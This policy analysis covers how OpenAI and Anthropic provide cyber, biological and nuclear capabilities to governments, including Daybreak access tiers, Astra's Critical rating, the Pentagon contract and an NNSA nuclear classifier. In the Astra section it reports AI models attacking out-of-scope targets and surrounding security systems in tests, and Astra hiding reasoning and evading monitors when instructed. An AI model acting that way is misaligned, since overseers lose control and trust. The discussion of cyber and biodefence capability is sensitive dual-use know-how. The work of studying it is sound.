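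A longer list of approved organisations also gives thieves more accounts to steal. If each organisation had an illustrative 0.1% chance per year of losing an account to a hostile user, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be about 14% for 150 organisations (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰) and about 86% for 2,000. Each loss would do much less damage than the theft of a model's files, and some of the 2,000 presumably have only the lower tier, but OpenAI can't close a hijacked account until it notices the hijacking.

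At the end of April OpenAI opened the scheme to government. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that vetted offices, from federal agencies to local councils, could now get versions with fewer guardrails. OpenAI's plan included "national security missions" among the government work it wanted to support. The company had recently held a workshop in Washington where officials from the Pentagon, the White House and other departments tried its latest model, but Gold names no agency, including those at the workshop, that had been approved for access.

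Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that the company did not think it alone should decide who gets its tools. Yet OpenAI decides every application to the scheme. She may have meant that the government should set the priorities, since she also said that OpenAI would take guidance from the White House.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of its main model at the time (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The same month it launched Daybreak, a set of security products built on these models. CyberScoop described Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated.

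In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber even more permissive. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, the update scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. Because this gain was small, customers were probably drawn mainly by the model's fewer refusals. OpenAI's help page that month listed the model's intended uses as "authorized offensive testing", including exploit development.

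In August OpenAI reorganised access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows the arrangement at the end of November, as OpenAI's help page described it.

| Tier | What the customer gets | Intended work | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary safeguards | Reviewing and patching code, general defence | Any user |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on several general models, but normally not on Astra | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to intrusions, testing patches | Approved individuals and organisations |
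| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on Astra and other general models, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Approved organisations only |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | The above, plus GPT-6 Cyber | The same | Organisations whose security set-up OpenAI has verified |

Blue and Red differ much more than their descriptions suggest. Blue removes the filters outside the model, while Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

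OpenAI wrote this test and chose requests that its ordinary models tend to refuse, so the results do not show that Blue is useless for everyday defence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates, which Blue should reduce. But an agency that wants help breaking into systems would get almost nothing on the list from Blue and nearly all of it from Red.

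To qualify for Blue, an individual must be an adult, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and the workflows they want to support. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase does not guarantee approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also connect from network addresses that OpenAI has approved. Governments have their own application form for Daybreak, but OpenAI has not published separate criteria for them.

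Approved customers may use Daybreak only for "authorized defensive cybersecurity work" on systems they own, run or have explicit permission to test. They must also accept a policy against cyber abuse, which OpenAI defines as compromising a computer system, including by dual-use work done with malicious intent or "without proper authorization". OpenAI does not say who must give authorisation. In the security industry, authorisation comes from the system's owner, so the NSA could not use Daybreak to enter an Iranian ministry's network even if American law allowed the operation.

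The rule would mean almost nothing for state customers if an agency could satisfy it with its own government's authorisation, since almost every state hacker has permission from a superior. The ordinary reading is therefore better, although OpenAI could agree to other terms in a government contract.

### Astra as the test case

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, saying in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it.

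OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. It said Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

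Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the user opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results are the most persuasive because the flaws were previously unknown, so Astra could not have memorised them.

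The published evidence still falls short of the Critical threshold, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, besides the work on V8, though it may have evidence it did not publish. A company can gain from advertising how powerful its model is, but this designation also delayed a flagship product, which makes exaggeration less likely.

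OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for this level. Its pause was narrower, stopping some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that month that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new security requirements and could continue.

OpenAI could argue that the halt never applied, because it had put the new safeguards in place before it made the designation. But the framework also asks for extreme caution with models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and Astra was in that position from 7 August at the latest. OpenAI continued developing the model while it was still working out what the standard required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had criticized the document as a weak commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that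 its safeguards worked. The handling of Astra supports that criticism, since OpenAI both set the standard and judged that it had met it.

OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into harmful cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted opportunities for the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

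In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, by contrast, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of tests ran without the production cyber safeguards, so the scenario probably explains much of the difference, and neither set shows how Astra would behave in a real operation. Monitoring may not settle the question either, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to. This matters for any agency that would rely on reading the model's reasoning to keep it within its orders.

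### Whether agencies have Astra's full functions

When OpenAI announced the release, it reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for "a small group of alpha testers", whom it did not name. It planned to extend them to Blue customers next. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. At least some agencies were therefore outside the first group.

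On 21 November, OpenAI was still working on the extension to Blue, according to its help page. At the end of the month, a Blue user could get reduced refusals on Astra only inside an organisation that also had approval for Red. OpenAI's description of Red mentions approved "business and enterprise organizations" but not governments, though this may only reflect the help page's audience.

In August OpenAI had also promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra. An agency might well test the model without its safeguards, but it would not be using it for operations. OpenAI has not publicly named any American defence or intelligence agency as having access to Astra's full cyber functions. It publishes no list of Red customers, so it may have approved one privately.

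### The Pentagon agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon covering classified networks on 27 February, during the government's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three excluded uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

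The contract language that OpenAI published is more qualified than this list. It forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise applies where the same authorities require a person's approval. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

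OpenAI relies on technical control as well as contract terms. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safeguards, including the filters, and runs and updates them itself. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers remain involved. OpenAI argues that this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the exclusions, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

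This is more control than a developer would usually have on a classified network, but it works well for only some of the limits. Running models only in the cloud makes it hard to put one inside a missile, but it does not prevent their use for hacking, because an attack on a foreign network can be prepared in a data centre.

None of the agreement's three exclusions covers offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon may use the system for any lawful purpose, and the clause on intelligence requires agencies to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose when they handle private information. Reading a foreign official's email would often meet that requirement. If the Pentagon asked for help with such an operation, the model's refusals would be more likely to block it than the contract would. GPT-5.6 Sol, released after the agreement, refused almost all of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.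 Because OpenAI controls the safeguards, it could relax those refusals for the Pentagon without changing the published terms.

Three days after the agreement, OpenAI added that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service without a new agreement. This excludes the NSA, the agency with the most obvious use for a hacking model. It is less clear whether it excludes Cyber Command, which is a military command but has the same leader as the NSA. Cyber Command's task force was assessing OpenAI's models for secret networks by May. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an agreement with the NSA since.

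### OpenAI's claim about other laboratories

OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company and gave no evidence. The claim fits Anthropic only in part, because Claude Gov had refused some government tasks before Anthropic resolved the problem.

OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work, and that it was not giving the department models with "guardrails off". Two months later it was offering vetted government offices versions with fewer guardrails, and in August it said Blue access "removes those guardrails", referring to the filters.

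The statements are compatible if Daybreak is a separate service for defenders and the Pentagon's classified copy keeps its filters. OpenAI may also regard the refusals it trains into the model, which Blue mostly leaves in place, as the main safeguards. Still, the contrast with other laboratories is weaker than it looked in February. OpenAI too has found that security professionals need models that refuse less, and it now relies on vetting and usage rules to make that acceptable.

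### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published general rules for this kind of work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The rules apply to the Pentagon agreement and to future partnerships. By then OpenAI had set up Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, several European countries and EU institutions, and was extending a similar approach to biodefence.

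OpenAI's principles exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They "do not categorically exclude" intelligence operations or "offensive and defensive military operations". The company rejects a fixed line between offence and defence because the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose and context.

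This reasoning has some merit. If an agency breaks into a criminal group's server to get the keys that would unlock a hospital's records, it is attacking a computer to defend a hospital. However, OpenAI draws this kind of line for Daybreak customers, who must work defensively on systems they have permission to test. A private security firm that broke into the same server for the same purpose would break Daybreak's rules. OpenAI evidently trusts governments with a judgement that it does not leave to companies. The reason it gives in the principles is that decisions involving force and intrusions on privacy belong to governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law.

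The principles do not mention cyber operations by name. They do not specify whether an agency may use a reduced-refusal model against foreign networks, whether it must report the flaws it finds, or how the principles fit with Daybreak's rules when a government is the customer. The rules on force may apply to sabotage, since a cyberattack that wrecks a power station could reasonably count as force, but copying files usually would not. Where the rules apply, a person need not approve every action if people make informed decisions about the target, duration and limits. An officer could therefore approve an operation and let an AI agent carry out thousands of steps alone, which is a lot to delegate to a model with Astra's mixed record of staying within scope.

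OpenAI expects its decisions on particular requests to build up into something like case law. It will share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, but does not promise to publish them, so the public may not find out whether it has already ruled on a request for offensive cyber help.

### Where defence becomes attack

In vulnerability research, attackers and defenders do the same work until the last step. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that could be combined to get past one of its protections. Its researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which has fixed at least one. An intelligence agency could have done the same work and kept the flaws secret. OpenAI also says the model found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges, the kind of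 collection an agency would like to have.

Defenders do benefit from this work. CERT Polska, Poland's computer security incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. A European review used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 reported problems they assessed. Both results come from OpenAI's account of its government work, but outside bodies did the checking.

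Red-teaming is closer to attack, because the team breaks in. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other models OpenAI compared refused. A red team could use the program to show a company what an intruder could steal, and a spy could make the same request to get into a target's accounts. The only difference is who owns the Mac, which the model cannot reliably determine.

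On 21 November, OpenAI's help page listed "authorized offensive testing" as a category of supported work, with exploit development among the examples. By the end of the month, OpenAI's description of its Red tier referred to "authorized security assessments" instead. The tier offered the same models, so the new wording does not seem to have changed what customers can do.

### NATO and Crossed Swords

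OpenAI announced its work with NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs and protects the alliance's networks, on 17 November. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reports that the agreed uses include reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming flaws and testing fixes. These uses are all defensive, which suits a body that relies on its member states for attacks. The agency's head, Dylan Browne, said that the tools "enhance our operational advantage", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, but this is too vague to be evidence of offensive use.

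OpenAI has not said which Daybreak tier NATO has. The headline of Tucker's report refers to OpenAI's "most advanced" cybersecurity AI, which would suggest Red, but OpenAI refers only to "advanced cybersecurity models". NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in a month. That is heavy use, but the figure does not show what it was for.

Crossed Swords, a yearly exercise organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, is a better test of the boundary. ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025) reported that the 2025 exercise trained about 240 people from some 40 countries in defence and in "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations". The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, said countries needed a wartime mentality in cyberspace, including strong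 offensive capabilities.

The 2026 exercise added training in which participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents "for cyber operations", with Daybreak in the technical environment. OpenAI emphasised that people oversaw the agents but did not say whether the agents attacked, defended or did both. Given what the exercise taught a year earlier, some probably attacked simulated targets.

If so, the exercise would still seem to satisfy Daybreak's rule on permission, because the organisers can authorise attacks on systems they have set up for the exercise. It is harder to say whether the work was "defensive". The participants learned to build agents that carry out operations, and officers from countries with offensive cyber units could use that skill at home. The permission rule limits which systems a customer may attack but not what people learn or build, and an agent that works in an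 exercise may need only a new target to be used in a real operation.

OpenAI also cannot infer the purpose of a request from the customer's identity. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, but in February 2022 its head publicly recruited volunteers for an "IT army" to attack Russian websites. Nothing suggests that Ukraine has used Daybreak for attacks, and it urgently needs defence because its power grid is under constant attack.

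### Whether a defensive purpose can be checked in secret

Enforcing a rule on defensive purpose requires knowing who is using the model, whose system they are working on and what they do with the result. OpenAI can check a commercial customer's identity and monitor its requests, so it may notice if the customer's agent starts probing a stranger's network. If a customer finds a serious flaw, OpenAI could in principle notice that the software's maker never received a report.

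On a classified network, it is much easier to establish who a user is than what they will do with a model's output. Suppose that two analysts ask a model to find a flaw in the same brand of router and write a working exploit. One wants to protect a military base that uses the router, and the other wants to break into a foreign ministry that uses it. Both work on a router that their agency bought, so both comply with a rule limiting work to owned systems while they use the model. The second analyst can then launch the exploit from another computer without involving the model or its filters.

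OpenAI's cleared staff could ask analysts what they are working on, or notice which products interest them, and so learn more than its filters can detect. But, like Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, they would work under secrecy rules, and a company would find it awkward to accuse an important customer on evidence it could not publish. OpenAI partly concedes this in its principles, where it accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in sensitive settings and gives the main supervisory role to government oversight officials, supported where necessary by audit logs and automated tools.

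Inspectors could learn more from such logs than the company could, because they may be able to compare them with the agency's operational records. An inspector who saw that an agency had found a flaw in March, never reported it and used it abroad in June would know that the purpose was not only defensive. Under the July principles, however, the attack would not in itself break OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI doesn't forbid governments to attack. The inspector could check only whether the operation was lawful and whether people had controlled it properly.

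OpenAI could set verifiable conditions for agencies that come through Daybreak instead of asking about their purpose. An agency could agree to submit the flaws it finds to the government's board and to let the model connect only to a fixed list of the agency's own networks. An inspector could check the submissions against the model's logs, and network controls could enforce the list. OpenAI already imposes a similar condition by limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses, though this controls where requests come from, not what they target.

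These conditions would still let an agency keep a flaw secret with the board's approval and exploit it later, so they would not guarantee that OpenAI's models were used only for defence. They would at least give someone outside the agency's operational staff a record of what the model had found. An agency that wanted to use the model for attacks would have good reason to refuse the conditions and ask for access under the Pentagon's terms instead.

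## Biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge for state programmes

No treaty bans intelligence agencies from owning hacking tools, so an agency that wants an AI model for cyberattacks can argue that its work is lawful. A government that wants a biological or chemical weapon cannot argue this, because almost every state has joined treaties that ban those weapons for all members. For nuclear weapons, the argument depends on the state, because the main treaty lets five states keep them and bans them for its other members.

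A biological or chemical laboratory that requests dangerous knowledge therefore has to show that the knowledge serves a permitted purpose, even if the laboratory belongs to a trustworthy government. The developer has to judge that purpose partly from what the laboratory's staff type into a model.

### How the treaties judge purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify a large stockpile.

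The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works in a similar way. Article II counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, so a waterworks may hold chlorine that would count as a chemical weapon if loaded into a bomb.

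The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead sets rules according to which state holds the weapons. It recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a device before 1967. It bars them from helping any other state make a bomb.

| Weapon | Who may have it under the treaty | What decides whether work is lawful | Who checks |
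|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | No member | Whether the type and quantity of the agent fit a peaceful or protective purpose | No international inspectorate |
| Chemical | No member | The intended purpose, and whether the type and quantity fit it | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Nuclear | Five states | Whether the state had tested a device before 1967 | The International Atomic Energy Agency, mainly in states without the weapons |

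Type and quantity matter because inspectors can measure them, unlike intent. A model's answer has no quantity, and the same paragraph on how a virus evades a vaccine could help a vaccine designer or a weapons designer. A developer can still consider the type of help. Questions about diagnosis usually have a protective use, while questions about mass production and release have fewer protective uses.

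The developer's own staff could also break the law. The United States, like other members of the treaty banning biological weapons, has to enforce the ban at home, and American law makes it a crime to knowingly help a foreign state develop a germ for use as a weapon. It exempts protective and peaceful research, so legality again depends on the purpose of the work.

### GPT-Rosalind for biodefence

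In May 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-sciences research, to selected American and allied government bodies with "approved public health and biodefense missions". OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early warning of outbreaks, response planning, diagnostic tests, and vaccines and drugs among the intended uses. OpenAI also sponsors access for outside developers of defensive tools, such as a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

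*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had briefed the White House and was bringing in public health agencies. About a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an order that would have set up a government review of powerful models before release. OpenAI was therefore setting its own terms for government access in biology.

OpenAI named three institutions in the programme. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories that design warheads, is using OpenAI's tools to interpret data and choose better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body, is working to develop vaccines faster, including for an Ebola outbreak. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the American military, plans to use the model to screen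 altered enzymes for therapies, countermeasures and "emerging biothreat characterization".

OpenAI approves missions as well as institutions, which comes close to the treaties' test of purpose. Approving institutions alone would not be enough, because Livermore studies vaccines and nuclear warheads on the same site, so knowing that a request comes from there does not reveal its purpose. The doubtful item on the list is biothreat characterisation, which means finding out how dangerous a germ or toxin could be. This can involve reading sequence data, or making the germ or toxin and testing it.

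OpenAI promises "safety, security, and accountability controls" for government partners but does not specify in the announcement what these are, who approves a mission, or whether approved partners get a model that refuses less. For its cyber models, however, OpenAI has published tiers and measured how often each one carries out a dangerous request.

### Models at the weapons laboratories

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos shared with scientists at Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mostly lists uses in civilian science, energy, and detecting biological and cyber threats. But the agreement also covers the laboratories' nuclear security programme, which OpenAI describes as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. For that work,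 OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from researchers with security clearances.

By August 2025 Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, gave the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats as two examples of what scientists would study there (NNSA, 2025). Warheads contain plutonium cores that are decades old, and the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so its scientists have had to work out by other means whether those cores would still function.

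Studying old plutonium is weapons work, though closer to maintaining weapons than to designing them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it. The NNSA also reported that its scientists and others used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications" across the national laboratories, but described only a few.

Anthropic's models are also used at the laboratories. *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, mentions nuclear deterrence among the research areas. This work came into doubt in early 2026, when the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses. Relations had improved by October, at least for science. MeriTalk's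 *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that Anthropic pledged $150 million, and OpenAI $200 million, to a federal research programme that the Energy Department oversees.

OpenAI's safety framework sets no nuclear threshold and offers little guidance on supplying a weapons laboratory beyond consulting "appropriate US government actors". It does not name them, but the National Nuclear Security Administration is the obvious one because the relevant knowledge is secret. The agency is likely to advise caution about a public model, since it wants to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but it has less reason to recommend limits on its own laboratories.

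### Whether anyone has asked for help designing a weapon

The public announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and the NNSA contain no evidence that a developer has received or agreed to a request for help designing a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon.

The nearest public case is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA scientists dropped from 32,000 feet over Utah in two flight tests in May 2026. According to NNSA (2026), the laboratories designed it with AI on the supercomputers Venado and El Capitan. The agency says 3D printing helped make it 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. It plans to use the flight data to improve "future systems" that it designs the same way.

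The announcement does not describe a warhead or name a commercial model. Venado runs OpenAI's models, so one of them may have contributed, but the AI could equally have been specialised engineering software. Some of the other laboratory projects the government has publicised are civilian. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

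The lack of public reports is weak evidence here, because warhead design is among the most secret work a government does. Even ordinary military contracts reach the public with parts missing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

If such a request came, it would be illegal for an American laboratory to make a biological or chemical weapon, but legal to make a new nuclear warhead. OpenAI's Pentagon contract excludes three uses, none of which covers warhead design. The Energy Department's laboratories have their own agreements with OpenAI, and the promised review of use cases is the only public sign of a limit on this work.

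### Anthropic's filter for nuclear questions

The NNSA has also helped Anthropic restrict nuclear knowledge. In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing the company's models, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet, to see whether they would reveal sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests, which took place in a top-secret computing environment. After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate questions about making a weapon from questions about energy, medicine or policy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes the resulting classifier, which labels each conversation as worrying or harmless.

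Because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of them produces the overall error of 3.8%. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more than the test suggests. If the test had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of them is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. In live use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together.

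When Anthropic described the classifier, it monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. It detects dangerous subjects, but not whether the user is authorised to discuss them. This hardly matters on a public service, because members of the public have no need to design warheads. At Los Alamos it would probably flag much of a weapons designer's ordinary work, so the laboratory would have to switch it off or ignore it and rely on its own security rules.

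It is also debatable how much the filter prevents. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which summarises a WIRED report, includes the objection that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. The hardest part for a new nuclear state is usually getting enriched uranium or plutonium. But a model could save such a state time on the engineering, and the filter has little effect on ordinary users.

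### What novices gain from a model

Good evidence on novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy.

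The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and people with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean a lower chance with AI, to 2.62.

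The trial was too small for its main result to be conclusive. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also used models about a year older than Anthropic's Mythos 5, although with their safety classifiers switched off.

The most useful part of the trial for a state laboratory is the researchers' explanation of the weak effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not recognise the mistakes or ask sharper questions, as an expert could. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like, which some staff at a state laboratory already know.

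So the same models might help a government scientist more than they helped these students, but the trial did not test that. It found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells, but nobody in the trial had much experience.

### What Mythos 5 offers an expert team

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 in June 2026 come closer to the situation of a state programme. Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, the model could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop new biological weapons faster and "materially increase their chances of success". It still judged the model to be below its upper threshold, which is about replacing the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

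The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Outside experts estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, roughly 36 times as long.

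Anthropic took the ranking as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but a ranking of six teams is weak evidence. If the kind of biologist made no difference, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). The ranking fits Anthropic's reading, but it also fits a small specialist advantage. All six teams had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it.

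In a separate trial, five teams used a version of the model without refusals to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, with the most help on delivery and spread and the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. In chemistry, the testers found that the model gave more help to users who already knew more.

This is consistent with the rice exercise, where general knowledge was enough, because the generalists there were trained scientists who could check the model's work and lacked only one narrow speciality. Across the tests, users needed enough skill to catch the model's mistakes, and above that level the model could fill particular gaps.

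If that is right, states with competent scientists but few world-class specialists have the most to gain. American and British laboratories already employ such specialists and would gain mostly speed. This is a reason to worry less about supplying them than about supplying a state that is trying to catch up, as long as nobody steals the model from them.

However, a state laboratory might turn a flawed plan into a working one. The teams in Anthropic's trials worked on paper, and their plans failed partly because of production, scaling up and physical effects that the model could not verify. A state laboratory has the equipment and staff to test these things. Anthropic's tests cannot show how often such testing would fix a plan.

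Anthropic responded by blocking frontier biology in the public version, Fable 5, and offering Mythos 5's biological abilities through a trusted-access programme for vetted users with "targeted beneficial use cases". Access therefore also depends on the user's purpose. A government vaccine laboratory could qualify, but Anthropic has not said whether it has admitted one.

### Biodefence that creates the threat it studies

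Biodefence scientists have a serious argument for a model that refuses less. A vaccine team may need to know which changes to a germ would defeat its vaccine, and a model that won't discuss them is of little use. The most reliable way to find out is often to make the changed germ and test it, which is where defensive research starts to resemble a weapons programme.

The United States had this dispute in 2001, when the New York Times disclosed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do so without being noticed, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to find out whether the American vaccine still worked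 against it.

The government called all three projects defensive and therefore lawful. Critics replied that the bomblet broke the convention, because the clause on weapons and means of delivery, unlike the one on germs, has no exception for protective purposes. The government's defenders could answer that the clause covers only devices "designed" for hostile use, which would exclude a copy built to measure a danger. The planned anthrax is easier to defend, because a small amount would have served a specific protective test.

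Critics also feared how other countries would see the projects. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and then run an enormous secret weapons programme, partly behind a civilian front. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same. Secret defensive work can encourage such beliefs, and the convention has no inspectors to correct them.

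Weeks after the disclosures, someone posted anthrax letters that killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert with a clearance at an institution with a lawful purpose, and vetting the institution would not have stopped him.

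These cases undermine the claim that a defensive purpose justifies removing safeguards for a whole laboratory, but such a purpose may still justify removing some. Researchers on the American anthrax project had a question that they could not fully answer with a harmless substitute, and a scientist with such a question may reasonably need a model that will discuss it.

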